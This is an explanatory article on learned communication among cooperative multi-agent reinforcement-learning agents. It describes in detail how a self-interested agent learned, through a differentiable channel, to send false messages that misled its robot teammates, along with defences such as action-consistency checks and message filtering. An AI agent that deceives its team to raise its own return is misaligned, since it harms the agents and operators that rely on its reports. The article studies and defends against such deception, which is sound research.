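# How cooperative agents can learn to communicate when some of them mislead the rest

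## How a team of agents learns what to tell one another

Robots searching a damaged building, drones flying in a flock and driverless cars meeting at a junction each sense only their own surroundings, but the right action for each depends on what the others sense and are about to do. So engineers let them exchange messages. For a long time people chose the content of these messages by hand; footballing robots, for instance, broadcast their position and their distance from the ball. Since about 2016 researchers have increasingly let agents learn what to send through *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, which trains several agents in a shared environment by rewarding the results of their actions. Training produces a *policy*, the function (here a neural network) that maps an agent's observations and the messages it receives to its next action.

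A policy that has learned to act on messages will also act on false ones. If a car brakes because another car reports that it is entering the junction, then a car with a broken position sensor can make it brake unnecessarily, and so can a car whose owner sends false reports to clear the road. How much harm a false message does depends on how the receiving network combines it with its other inputs, which depends on how the team learned to communicate.

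### Limited views and shared training

Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, measured how much communication helps simulated cars avoid collisions. Up to ten cars at a time cross a four-way junction on a 14-by-14 grid. Each car sees only the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, chooses at every step whether to drive on or brake, and can send messages to all the others. A run of 40 steps counts as a failure if any cars collide. With a simple feedforward network as controller, cars failed in 20.6% of runs without communication and 2.2% with it. With a network that keeps a memory from step to step, the rates were 9.4% and 1.6%. When the experimenters removed the cars' vision, so that each car knew about the others only through their messages, the communicating cars still succeeded in 90% of runs.

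Researchers usually model such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. It consists of the possible states of the world, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, a rule that gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and a reward. "Partially observable" means that no agent sees the state itself, only an observation that correlates with it. The agents try to maximise their *return*, the sum of the rewards they collect in an episode, often with a reward *t* steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$, where $\gamma$ is below 1. Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, write the policy of agent *i* as $\pi_i(a_i \mid \tau_i, m_{-i})$, the probability that it takes action $a_i$ given its own history $\tau_i$ of observations and actions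 and the messages $m_{-i}$ from everyone else, through which a misleading sender can influence its choice.

Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) point out in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and none sees the whole state. This partial observability also makes lies hard to catch, because a receiver that could check a report against its own view would seldom need the report.

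Most learned channels come out of *centralised training with decentralised execution*. During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm may use everything: all observations, all actions, all messages. Afterwards each agent runs its policy on its own observations and on whatever messages reach it. Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, use the extra information in a common way. Alongside the policy they train a second network, the critic, which takes the internal states $h_1,\dots,h_N$ and the actions $a_1,\dots,a_N$ of all *N* agents and estimates $\hat{Q}$, the return that the team can expect from that point on. The policy's parameters $\theta$ then move along the gradient

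$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid h_i)\,\hat{Q}(h_1,\dots,h_N,a_1,\dots,a_N)\right],$$

which makes an action more probable the higher the return that the critic expects from it. Because the critic takes everybody's actions into account, its estimates give a much less noisy gradient than a separate critic for each agent would. Once training ends the agents no longer need it.

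Losing the critic creates a security problem because, outside the simulator, no component has access to every agent's internal state. No part of the team can therefore check a message against the situation it is supposed to describe. The receivers were also trained only on messages from teammates that were learning to communicate for the team's benefit. Unless someone deliberately adds bad senders, this training gives the receivers no reason to doubt the messages they receive.

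Within a single time step, the policy is a chain of operations. *Graph Neural Networks for Decentralized Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Li, Gama and colleagues, 2019) describes a clear example, for robots that must reach their goals on a cluttered grid without colliding. Each robot starts from a small map of its surroundings that marks the obstacles, the other robots in view and the goal (or its direction, if the goal is out of sight). An *encoder*, here a convolutional network of the kind common in image recognition, compresses the map into 128 numbers. The robot sends these numbers, called the *message*, to every robot within radio range. Each receiver combines the messages that arrive with its own into one input, a step called *aggregation*. A small final network turns the result into probabilities for five actions: up, down, left, right or stay put.

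The parts of the chain train together, and the 128 numbers in the message come to carry whatever information improved the robots' actions during training. Nobody assigns the numbers a meaning, so an engineer who intercepts a message can't simply read "obstacle ahead" from it or see that the claim is false.

### From broadcasts to attention and graphs

Agents are slow to learn communication from reward alone. A useful message leads to a reward only if the receiver already interprets it correctly; otherwise, the sender learns to stop sending it. Foerster and colleagues tried two solutions. In the first, sending a message is one more action that each agent learns by trial and error. In the second, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), a *differentiable channel* connects the sender's network directly to the receiver's during training. The receiver's error flows back through this channel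 as a gradient, so training adjusts each component of the message according to its effect on the receiver. The tasks allowed only discrete messages during execution, so DIAL sends noisy real numbers during training and rounds them to 0 or 1 afterwards.

When agents train over a differentiable channel, the gradient adjusts their messages to increase some return, whether or not the messages are true. If that return belongs to one agent alone, the messages will serve that agent. Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020) found in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that a self-interested agent trained over such a channel learned to mislead its team.

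The model behind the traffic figures, CommNet, appeared in the same month as DIAL. Each agent *j* among *J* agents keeps a hidden vector $h_j$, and its incoming communication is the plain average of the others' vectors:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j' \neq j} h_{j'}.$$

Agents can join or leave without any change to the network, since an average works for any number of terms. Sukhbaatar and colleagues also tried a local version, in which each car averages only over the cars within range, and noted that this amounts to a graph whose edges change as the cars move. On a hard map with four connected junctions, the failure rate was 26.9% without communication, 22.5% with the broadcast and 21.1% with the local version. The last two figures are hardly distinguishable, because the spread between training runs was three to six points. Both kinds of communication helped much less on this map than on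 the simple one.

An average gives everyone the same say, however irrelevant the contribution. By 2018 several groups had turned to attention, a mechanism that computes a weight for each incoming message. In TarMAC a message consists of a signature $k_i$ and a value $v_i$. The receiver *j* produces a query $q_j$ from its own internal state, and the weight it gives to sender *i* depends on how well query and signature match:

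$$\alpha_{ji} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(\frac{q_j^{\mathsf T} k_i}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right), \qquad c_j = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\alpha_{ji}\,v_i .$$

Here $d_k$ is the length of the signature, and the softmax makes the weights positive and lets them add up to 1. In one of the tests agents moved about a picture made of coloured shapes, and each had to find a given colour while seeing only a small patch around itself. When agent 2 passed over blue, agent 4, whose goal was blue, began to attend to agent 2 and later arrived at the right spot. (Das and colleagues infer that the signature encoded the colour and the value the coordinates.)

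These weights measure relevance, so they help against irrelevant messages but not necessarily against false ones. Das and colleagues stress that the sender's signature helps set the weight, so both sender and receiver influence how much the receiver listens. A sender that learns which signatures attract attention can presumably give its own false values more influence than an average would have allowed. *Attentional Communication*, or ATOC, another system of 2018, uses attention to decide whether an agent should start communicating at all; if so, the agent forms a group with others nearby. According to the review *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), attention adds computation because the network has to score every pair of agents both in training and in use.

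Robotics groups approached the problem through signal processing, starting from the limited range of a radio. They describe the team by a *communication graph*, with agents as nodes and an edge wherever one agent can send a message to another. On this graph they run a *graph neural network*, in which each node combines its own data with data passed along the edges. Tolstaya, Paulos and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Decentralized Controllers for Robot Swarms with Graph Neural Networks*, taught simulated flocks of 100 robots to match velocities this way. Like Li and colleagues, they trained the network to imitate a central planner with complete information. Blumenkamp and Prorok trained the same kind of network with reinforcement learning. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Decentralized Flocking Controllers with Spatio-Temporal Graph Neural Network*, trained a related flocking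 controller by imitation and moved it from simulation to a group of small Crazyflie drones.

Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, describe attention as the standard for communication in this field. Their system, SLIM, encodes the observation and compresses the encoding into a short message. Each receiver then applies a transformer-style attention block to the current step's messages and, where the task requires memory, to a store of all earlier ones. The sender's action network receives the uncompressed encoding, so shortening the message does not impair the sender's own decisions. Pina and colleagues also use attention, and add a training term that rewards messages that help predict an agent's next observation. Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2026) combine attention with graphs in *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication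 and Coordination*, the public version of a 2024 journal article. They use attention along the edges of a graph to connect robots of different types, which exchange short strings of bits.

Canesse and colleagues trained several generations of these systems under the same limit on message traffic. On an easy traffic junction where cars have no vision, SLIM succeeded in 99.3% of runs, CommFormer (a transformer design from 2024) in 84.5%, TarMAC in 65.5% and CommNet in 31.2%. The exact gaps are unreliable because each system had only four training runs, TarMAC's results varied by some 30 points between them, and CommNet did far better with blind cars in its inventors' own version of the task. Every agent in the comparison was also honest. In a team with a dishonest member, SLIM's store of old messages, which clearly helped in two tasks where the past matters, would keep a false report available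 to the receiver until the end of the episode.

### The graph filter

The graph networks of the robotics groups rest on one formula, and many of the problems with misleading messages are already visible in it. Suppose that *N* agents each hold a vector of *F* numbers, such as the output of their encoders. Stack these vectors as the rows of a matrix $\mathbf{X}$. The graph filter, in the form that Blumenkamp and Prorok use, computes

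$$\mathbf{X}' = \sum_{k=0}^{K} \mathbf{S}^k\,\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{H}_k .$$

The *N* × *N* matrix $\mathbf{S}$ describes which agents can send to which. The entry in row *i* and column *j* is 1 if agent *j* can send to agent *i*, and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues also allow other values, to express the strength of a link. The number *k* counts *hops*, the links a piece of information has crossed, and *K* is the largest number of hops the designer allows. $\mathbf{S}^k$ is $\mathbf{S}$ multiplied by itself *k* times, and $\mathbf{S}^0$ leaves everything where it is. Each hop count *k* has its own matrix of learned weights, $\mathbf{H}_k$, with *F* rows and *F′* columns. Row *i* of the result $\mathbf{X}'$ contains *F′* numbers for agent *i*. A simple nonlinear function then acts on each number, and a designer can stack several such layers before the network that picks the action.

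The formula looks like something a central computer would have to evaluate. In fact each agent can compute its own row. Row *i* of $\mathbf{S}\mathbf{X}$ is

$$[\mathbf{S}\mathbf{X}]_i = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_i} s_{ij}\,\mathbf{x}_j ,$$

where $\mathcal{N}_i$ is the set of agents that can send to *i*, $s_{ij}$ is the entry of $\mathbf{S}$ and $\mathbf{x}_j$ is the vector that *j* holds. All other agents have a zero in that row and drop out, so agent *i* needs only to add up what its neighbours send. For two hops, $\mathbf{S}^2\mathbf{X}$ equals $\mathbf{S}(\mathbf{S}\mathbf{X})$: every agent sends on the sum it has just computed, and every agent again adds up what arrives. After *K* such exchanges agent *i* has one vector for each hop count, multiplies each by the matching $\mathbf{H}_k$ and adds the results. As Li and colleagues put it, multiplication from the left mixes data between agents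 and must respect the graph, whereas multiplication from the right mixes numbers inside one agent and needs no radio at all. Since each hop in each layer costs a round of messages before anyone can act, they recommend few layers and short filters.

Every agent uses the same weights $\mathbf{H}_k$, so a filter trained on a small team runs unchanged on a large one. *Graphs, Convolutions, and Neural Networks* (Gama, Isufi and colleagues, 2020) describes a related property, permutation equivariance, which means that renumbering the agents reorders the outputs to match and changes nothing else. The filter therefore cannot single out an unreliable agent by its number, and nothing in $\mathbf{S}$ or $\mathbf{H}_k$ as defined here reflects trust in a sender.

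A line of three agents shows how this works. Agent 2 can exchange messages with agents 1 and 3, which are out of range of each other. Each agent holds one number (so *F* = *F′* = 1). Agent 1 holds 1, agent 2 holds 2 and agent 3 holds 4. The filter weights are 1 for zero hops, 0.5 for one hop and 0.25 for two.

| Agent | Own number | Sum after one hop | Sum after two hops | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
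| 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 3.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 + 4 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 2 + 0.5 × 5 + 0.25 × 4 = 5.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 5 = 6.25 |

Agent 1's two-hop sum is 5 because agent 2 passes on everything it received in the first round, including the 1 that came from agent 1. Information can travel back along the link it arrived by, and the powers of $\mathbf{S}$ include these round trips.

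Now let agent 3 report 40 instead of 4. Agent 2 receives 1 and 40, passes on 41, and the output of agent 1 becomes 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 41 = 12.25. It has almost quadrupled, although agents 1 and 3 are not neighbours and agent 2 did exactly what it should. Agent 2's own output goes from 5.5 to 23.5. In general, in this one-number case and before any nonlinearity, a false excess $\delta$ in the report of agent *j* shifts the output of agent *i* by

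$$\delta \sum_{k=0}^{K} h_k\,[\mathbf{S}^k]_{ij},$$

where $h_k$ is the weight for *k* hops and $[\mathbf{S}^k]_{ij}$ counts the routes of *k* links from *j* to *i*. Here $\delta$ is 36, the only route from agent 3 to agent 1 has two links with weight 0.25, and the shift is 9. Nothing caps it: a report of 400 would do ten times as much damage and then some. Averages in place of sums soften the blow without stopping it. If each agent in the line divides what it receives by its number of neighbours, the false report lifts agent 1 from 2.625 to 7.125, half the earlier shift, and a liar can make up for that by doubling the exaggeration.

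The excess is also hard to trace. As Tolstaya and colleagues point out, agents forward the aggregate of what they heard, not a list of who reported what. In the line, agent 1 could subtract its own 1 from the 41 and find that agent 2's other neighbours reported a total of 40. If there were two of them, they might have reported 20 each, or 4 and 36, and agent 1 could not tell which. Delays can also make an honest report look wrong. In a moving flock, there may be only one exchange per time step, so data from two hops away is two steps old by the time an agent uses it.

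### Where bad messages come from

Agent 3's reason for reporting 40 doesn't change this arithmetic, but it greatly affects what a designer can do about the report.

Agent 3 may be *faulty*: a sensor has slipped or a processor returns garbage, so its messages are wrong but serve no goal. It may be *self-interested*, meaning that someone trained it to maximise its own return and ignore the others' returns. Such an agent distorts its reports when doing so raises its return, for example by keeping rivals away from something it wants, and may be accurate the rest of the time. Or it may be *malicious*, aiming to lower the return of the team or of a chosen victim, as when an intruder has taken over one of the robots. All three are *non-cooperative agents* because they depart from the messaging the team trained for. Researchers speak of *adversarial communication* when messages lower the receivers'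 performance, even if nobody built the sender to do harm. Non-cooperative agents are often also *anonymous*, meaning that only their messages or behaviour distinguish them from the cooperative ones.

The fourth possibility is that agent 3 sent 4 and something changed it on the way. Radio noise does this all the time, and an attacker with a transmitter may do it on purpose. Seraj and colleagues added random noise to the channel of a mixed robot team until the signal was only about twice as strong as the noise (3.24 decibels), and the team performed only 4.57% worse than with a perfect channel. An attacker is a more serious problem, because one who can choose which part of a message to alter will choose the part that most affects the receiver's action.

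Authentication and encryption are standard tools against deliberate alteration of messages in transit. With authentication, the sender uses a secret key to compute a short code from the message and attaches it, so the receiver can check that the message came from a holder of the key and that nobody has changed it since. This also keeps out strangers who pose as team members. Encryption makes the content unreadable to outsiders, so they can't tell which changes would serve their purpose. Neither tool repairs a damaged message or recovers a jammed one, but the receiver knows not to use a message that fails the authentication check.

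Neither helps with the other three sources, because there the number is already false before any cryptography is applied. A robot with a broken sensor puts a valid signature on a wrong reading. A self-interested agent is a legitimate member with a valid key, and a malicious agent that has captured a teammate's hardware has probably captured its key too. The check establishes who sent the message and that it arrived intact, but not whether it is true.

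The check establishes even less when messages are aggregated. Agent 1 can verify that agent 2 sent the 41, but the code agent 3 attached to its 40 is lost in the addition. The team could instead forward every original message with its code, although traffic would then grow quickly with the size of the team. Agent 1 could then verify that agent 3 had reported 40, but it still couldn't tell that the right number was 4.

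## A coverage experiment in which one agent learned to mislead its team

An agent can learn to send false reports, like agent 3's report of 40, without anyone telling it to. Blumenkamp and Prorok showed this in 2020 with simulated robots exploring a grid. They trained a cooperative team, then replaced one member with a self-interested agent and left the others unchanged. The new agent learned to send messages that misled its teammates about what the team had already explored. It collected more than twice as much as it did when its messages could not reach them.

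### A shared channel with separate weights

Researchers had usually trained agents with conflicting aims as separate learning systems in one environment. Gradients don't pass between these systems, so no agent could use the effect of its messages inside the others' networks to learn what to send. The graph filter lets gradients pass between agents, but all agents use the same weights $\mathbf{H}_k$, and an agent with different aims needs its own weights.

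Blumenkamp and Prorok kept the common channel and let the weights differ. Agent *i* now computes

$$\mathbf{x}'_i = \sum_{k=0}^{K} [\mathbf{S}^k]_i\,\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{H}_k^{i},$$

where $[\mathbf{S}^k]_i$ is row *i* of $\mathbf{S}^k$ and $\mathbf{H}_k^{i}$ contains agent *i*'s own weights for information that has crossed *k* links. The mixing between agents works as before, and agents may also share weights. In the experiments all the cooperative agents use one set of parameters, $\theta^c$, and the self-interested agent *n* uses another, $\theta^n$. Each set covers the whole chain from encoder to action network, so the self-interested agent has its own encoder and can turn the same observation into a different message.

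Since the channel is differentiable from end to end, the probability $\pi^j_{\theta^c\theta^n}(a^j \mid z)$ that a cooperative agent *j* picks action $a^j$ depends on both sets of parameters. Here *z* stands for all the agents' observations, which reach *j* through their messages.

### The two training rules

Both rules use the *advantage* $A^i$, an estimate of how much more return agent *i* collects than the critic expected in that situation. When independent agents learn by policy gradient, agent *i*'s advantage changes only the probability of agent *i*'s own action. The cooperative rule spreads the credit over the whole team:

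$$g^i = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_\theta \log \pi^j_\theta(a^j \mid z)\,A^i(s)\right].$$

If agent 1 finds more new cells than expected, the update raises the probability of everything agents 1 to 6 just did, because any of them may have helped by moving aside or sending a useful message. The full update sums $g^i$ over all agents. The agents' individual log-probabilities add up to the log-probability of the team's joint action, so the total equals the ordinary policy gradient for a single large agent whose reward is the sum of everyone's rewards. Known theorems then guarantee convergence to a local maximum of that sum if the policy is differentiable, the updates are slow enough and the critic has a suitable form.

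For the self-interested agent the rule becomes

$$g^n = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j} \nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j_{\theta^c\theta^n}(a^j \mid z)\,A^n(s)\right].$$

The sum still runs over the actions of all the agents. But the only advantage in it is the self-interested agent's own, and the derivative $\nabla_{\theta^n}$ changes only that agent's parameters. By the same argument as before, this rule climbs to a local maximum of the self-interested agent's return. (For the actual training Blumenkamp and Prorok built both rules into proximal policy optimisation, a common algorithm that limits how far one update can change a policy, so the theorems justify the rules without strictly guaranteeing the results.)

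Take the term for one teammate *j*. Its parameters stay fixed, so the self-interested agent can change the probability of $a^j$ only through the message $m_n$ that it sends. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j = \left(\frac{\partial m_n}{\partial \theta^n}\right)^{\!\mathsf T} \frac{\partial \log \pi^j}{\partial m_n}.$$

The right-hand factor measures how the teammate's choice changes with the message, and the left-hand factor measures how the message changes with the sender's parameters. Multiplying by $A^n$ strengthens the features of the message that led the teammate to act in a way that benefited the sender.

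In a small invented example, a teammate stands at a fork in a corridor and turns right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-2m})$, where *m* is one number in the message. In the code the team learned, a positive *m* means somebody has already covered the left-hand corridor. The self-interested agent is close to that corridor and at first sends *m* = 0, so *p* is one half. If the teammate turns right, the agent has the left-hand corridor to itself and collects 5 cells. If the teammate turns left, the agent collects 3. The critic's estimate is 4, so the advantage is +1 for a right turn and −1 for a left turn.

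When the teammate turns right, the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to *m* is $2(1-p) = 1$, and multiplying it by the advantage of +1 gives +1. When the teammate turns left, the derivative of $\log(1-p)$ is $-2p = -1$, and multiplying it by the advantage of −1 gives +1. The update therefore increases *m* in both cases. After one step of size 0.5, *m* is 0.5 and the teammate turns right with probability 0.73. In a real network the update changes the parameters that produce *m*, but *m* still increases.

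The rule has no term for whether anybody has covered the left-hand corridor, or for truth, deception or harm to the teammate. The message becomes false because of how the task gives reward. Diverting a teammate increases the agent's reward only if the corridor still contains uncovered cells, so claiming that somebody has covered it helps the agent when the claim is untrue. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore stress that such an agent need not be adversarial by design.

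The sum over teammates is essential for the self-interested agent to learn to mislead them. With only the term for its own action, the agent would get no credit for how its messages affected the others, and the messages would change only as a by-product of learning to move.

### Three tasks and three phases

In the coverage task, six agents explore a 24-by-24 grid in which randomly placed obstacles fill 40% of the cells. An agent earns a reward of 1 for each cell it is the first to cover. It perceives its position, nearby obstacles and its own past coverage, but it learns what the others have covered only from messages, which have a fixed range. The split coverage task uses a grid of the same size, divided down the middle by a wall with a one-cell gap. The six agents start on the left, but only cells on the right earn a reward, so they must pass through the gap before dividing up the area.

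In the path planning task, 16 agents move around a 12-by-12 grid laid out like a warehouse. Each agent has its own goal and earns a reward of 1 for every time step, out of 50, that it spends there. Only one agent fits in a cell, and none can see where the others are, so they need messages to avoid blocking one another.

Every task had the same three phases. First the team trained cooperatively. Then one self-interested agent joined and trained while the others' policies stayed frozen, and the experimenters measured its return with and without its messages reaching the others. Finally the cooperative agents resumed training with it present. In every task, the self-interested agent trained for longer than the team initially had, with 40 million time steps to the team's 20 million in coverage, 15 million to 2 million in split coverage, and 35 million to 16 million in path planning.

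The results below are average returns per agent over 100 test episodes, with one standard deviation.

| Task | Whose return | Cooperative team, with messages | Cooperative team, no messages | Self-interested agent sends messages | Self-interested agent silent | After the team adapts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Team | 67.1 ± 2.8 | 63.2 ± 5.9 | 45.6 ± 5.2 | 58.6 ± 2.3 | 60.8 ± 2.7 |
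| Coverage | Self-interested agent | – | – | 103.7 ± 21.1 | 45.5 ± 10.0 | 32.9 ± 13.3 |
| Split coverage | Team | 52.9 ± 0.5 | 38.9 ± 11.0 | 34.8 ± 3.0 | 47.5 ± 1.9 | 50.8 ± 1.4 |
| Split coverage | Self-interested agent | – | – | 90.9 ± 15.0 | 27.6 ± 9.4 | 10.4 ± 6.8 |
| Path planning | Team | 29.1 ± 6.0 | 22.4 ± 6.6 | 8.9 ± 4.3 | 28.0 ± 6.6 | 27.1 ± 5.0 |
| Path planning | Self-interested agent | – | – | 37.7 ± 10.1 | 17.8 ± 19.8 | 5.6 ± 13.8 |

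Sending messages raised the self-interested agent's return by 128% in coverage, 229% in split coverage and 112% in path planning. When it sent no messages, it got a lower return than its teammates in all three tasks, so ignoring their interests was not enough to give it an advantage.

The team's average in coverage drops from 67.1 to 45.6, but part of that drop is probably an artefact of how the averages were calculated. In split coverage, the right half of the grid has at most 288 cells and each cell gives a reward only once, so six agents could not have averaged 52.9, which would total 317. Five times 52.9 is 264.5, close to the 264.9, 265.1 and 264.4 that all six agents collected together in the three columns with a self-interested agent. In the main coverage task, likewise, six times 67.1 is 403, but only about 346 cells are free. The purely cooperative figures therefore seem to describe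 five agents, or six agents' total divided by five. Comparing the columns where the self-interested agent talks and where it is silent avoids this problem, because the team is the same size in both. In that comparison, its messages reduced its teammates' average return by 22% in coverage, 27% in split coverage and 68% in path planning.

These columns also show how much of the teammates' lost reward went to the self-interested agent. In split coverage, it gained 63.3 by sending messages and its five teammates together lost 63.5, so nearly every cell they lost went to it. In the main coverage task, it gained 58.2 and they lost 65. Path planning was far more wasteful, since the self-interested agent gained 19.9 while its fifteen teammates together lost about 286, roughly 14 for every 1 it gained. A robot that waits or takes a detour because of a false message loses time that no other robot can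 use. The misled team averaged 8.9, much less than the 22.4 of a team that had never communicated.

### Decoding the messages

The returns alone don't show that the messages were false, since a message can change what teammates do without misinforming them. Blumenkamp and Prorok therefore built an *interpreter*, a network trained to reconstruct an agent's observation from the message that the encoder made from it. They recorded pairs of observations and messages from the cooperative agents, using 50,000 for training and 5,000 for testing. Training counted reconstruction errors only in the parts of the observation that matter for working together, such as the map of the agent's own coverage.

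The maps reconstructed from cooperative agents' messages resembled the true ones. The interpreter scored significantly worse on the self-interested agent's messages in all three tasks. In sequences of example maps, the cooperative agents' messages decode at each moment to roughly the area they have covered, while the self-interested agent's messages decode to something else. In path planning, the self-interested agent's messages decode to a goal it doesn't have.

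A possible innocent explanation is that the self-interested agent reported true maps in a code of its own. The interpreter had learned only the cooperative code and would decode such messages into nonsense. But the teammates had learned only the cooperative code too, so a message in another code would misinform them anyway. More direct evidence comes from a second interpreter, which Blumenkamp and Prorok trained on the output of the graph network inside each receiver to reconstruct that agent's estimate of what the whole team had covered. With the self-interested agent's messages switched on, the cooperative agents' estimates became wrong. This evidence is a set of example maps rather than a score, but it comes from the point in the network just before the receiver chooses its action.

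The false information also had to bring rewards quickly, because training in the coverage tasks discounted rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. A cell collected 20 steps later counted for only about an eighth as much as one collected at once. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether agents would learn slower deceptions, such as sending many honest messages to set up one useful lie.

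### Removing the competition, and letting the team learn

If the self-interested agent misleads its teammates because it competes with them for cells, it should stop when there is nothing to compete for. To test this, Blumenkamp and Prorok closed off the two halves of a grid but left the communication graph connected. They put the self-interested agent alone in the left half and the cooperative agents in the right. The self-interested agent quickly learned to cover its own half, and the team's return stayed level throughout. Switching its messages on or off made no difference. When they put it in the right half with the others, its messages made a difference again.

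The training rule predicts this result. If nothing a teammate does can affect the self-interested agent's return, then $A^n$ doesn't depend on $a^j$. The probabilities of the teammate's actions always add up to 1, so raising one lowers others, and the average of $\nabla_{\theta^n} \log \pi^j$ over those actions is zero. The updates therefore don't consistently push the message in any direction. The control supports only the claim that selfish agents learned to lie when they shared something scarce with the receivers, not that selfish agents lie in general.

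In the last phase the team adapted to the self-interested agent, whose average fell to 32.9 in coverage, 10.4 in split coverage and 5.6 in path planning, each less than it earned when silent. The team's averages recovered to 60.8, 50.8 and 27.1. Blumenkamp and Prorok call this a return to the level of the purely cooperative team, but if the averages do have the flaw described above, the team exceeded that level. If six agents divided the 265 cells in split coverage equally, each would get about 44, so the adapted team was taking much of the self-interested agent's share.

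It is unclear how the team managed this. The cooperative agents can't single out a teammate by its number, but the interpreter's scores show that the self-interested agent's messages differ from theirs, and a network can learn to discount a recognisable kind of message. It could also learn to infer something useful from lies that follow a fixed pattern. Either way, the team was adapting to one particular agent. Blumenkamp and Prorok left training both sides at once to future work, so their recovery figures don't show what would happen if the self-interested agent could change its messages in response.

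### How far the result carries

All three tasks take place in a small simulated grid with only one self-interested agent. Several self-interested agents might reinforce one another's lies or, since each also receives messages, mislead one another. The standard deviations in the table describe variation between test episodes, not between separate training runs. Episodes varied a lot in path planning, where the silent self-interested agent averaged 17.8 with a standard deviation of 19.8.

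Freezing the team resembles deploying a robot with a finished policy, but it gives the sender a target that cannot learn from being misled. In *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2023) derived a similar gradient for a sender whose receiver has interests of its own, also with a term that runs through the receiver's policy. Their receiver keeps learning and can come to ignore the sender altogether, so they add constraints that make the messages worth following for the receiver as well.

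The sender's access to its teammates is harder to justify. In training, the gradient passed through the teammates' real networks, which requires a copy of their parameters. Someone who owns one robot in a fleet that shares a single policy might have such a copy and could train against it in a simulator, but an outsider would not. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026), a study of how agents can learn to manage their reputation, argues that access to other agents' parameters during training is defensible only when everyone is cooperating. Its agents instead fit private models of the others to their publicly observable behaviour and pass gradients through those models. If such models can be made accurate enough for a robot team, a misleading sender would only need to observe its teammates.

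The table also lacks a comparison with a self-interested agent that sends correct messages. The agent either sent what it had learned to send or sent nothing, so part of its 128% gain might have come from sending messages at all, whatever they said. Piazza and Behzadan (2023), in *A Theory of Mind Approach as Test-Time Mitigation Against Emergent Adversarial Communication*, made this comparison when they reran the coverage task. They used the published code but trained a smaller team of five for 6 million steps, trained the self-interested agent for another 6 million, and tested it with three cooperative agents. Its gains again came directly from the team's losses. When they made it send correct messages instead, the team did about as well as when it sent none. So most of the harm came from the false messages, and little from having a selfish robot on the grid. They report the results as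 curves, without numerical tables, but they trained both policies independently of the original experiment and got the same outcome.

### Checking words against actions

Piazza and Behzadan also proposed a remedy that needs no further training. It borrows the idea of *theory of mind*, reasoning about what another agent believes and intends. Agents must send their plain observations along with the learned vectors. The receiver feeds the reported observation into its own policy to find what a cooperative agent would do there, then compares that with what the sender does next. A sender loses credibility if, for example, it reports open ground to its left and then turns right, and nothing in its report explains the turn.

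Agent *j* starts with a belief of 1 that agent *i* is trustworthy. If the action observed at step *t* is consistent with the predicted one, the belief rises by $s\,c/t$, where *c* is the number of consistent actions so far and *s* sets the speed of learning. If it is inconsistent, the belief falls by $s\,d/t$, where *d* is the number of inconsistent actions so far. An action counts as consistent if the critic rates it no more than a set threshold below the best action. Agent *j* then uses its belief to decide whether to use agent *i*'s messages.

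In the coverage task this worked about as well as a filter that had learned what normal messages look like and rejected unusual ones. The difference appeared once the team had adapted to the self-interested agent. Adaptation had changed the honest agents' messages as well, so the filter began to reject them and lost its usefulness, whereas the comparison of reports with actions worked as before. (The filter was a simple stand-in. Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation*, tested a more elaborate one on the coverage task, with one self-interested agent among six.)

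The method makes mistakes, mostly by distrusting honest agents. This may be partly because Piazza and Behzadan set the learning rate to 3.7, so a single inconsistent action at the second step subtracts 1.85 from a belief that started at 1. The method also requires agents to observe one another, to have either identical policies or access to each other's, and to keep the critic after training. An outside authority must confirm every agent's location.

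The self-interested agent in these tests had learned to mislead a team that lacked the defence. An agent trained against the defence would have to choose lies that fit its own movements, such as a false coverage map on which its next step still looks sensible. That leaves fewer lies to choose from, but some would probably still benefit the agent. Piazza and Behzadan tried to compute harmful messages directly, but had little success with targeted attacks on the graph network. They suspect that it is harder to find one message that changes the actions of many receivers than an input that fools a single network.

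### Training agents to need messages less

In *The Power in Communication*, Piazza, Behzadan and Sarkadi (2024) reduced the damage from misleading messages by changing how the receiver is trained. They defined a sender's power over a receiver as the difference between the return the receiver expects with the actual message and with the worst message the sender could have sent. During cooperative training, they penalized this power by mixing into each reward the reward the receiver would have got after a hostile message and a hostile action. A receiver can lower the penalty by finding ways to do the task that don't depend on the messages it receives.

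The idea was tested in a game where three predators search a 5-by-5 grid for prey, each seeing only the cells next to it. Predators that had always communicated in training succeeded in every episode in cooperative conditions, in 84% of episodes with messages switched off, and in none in competitive conditions with messages on. With the penalty, the success rate was 100% in all three settings.

A perfect score on such a small grid mostly shows that the predators could find the prey without help. In the other game, one agent should open a blue door after its partner has opened a red one, and a third agent reports whether the partner can be trusted. The ordinary team finished in two steps because the blue agent acted on trust. The blue agent trained with the penalty was more independent and waited to see the red door open, so the team took three steps, which halves the reward under the rules.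 When the reports turned hostile, the agent trained with the penalty earned 0.497 on average, while one trained without it earned 0.368. This caution would presumably reduce performance much more where agents can get the information only from messages, as with the other robots' goals in the warehouse.

### Misleading messages without a gradient

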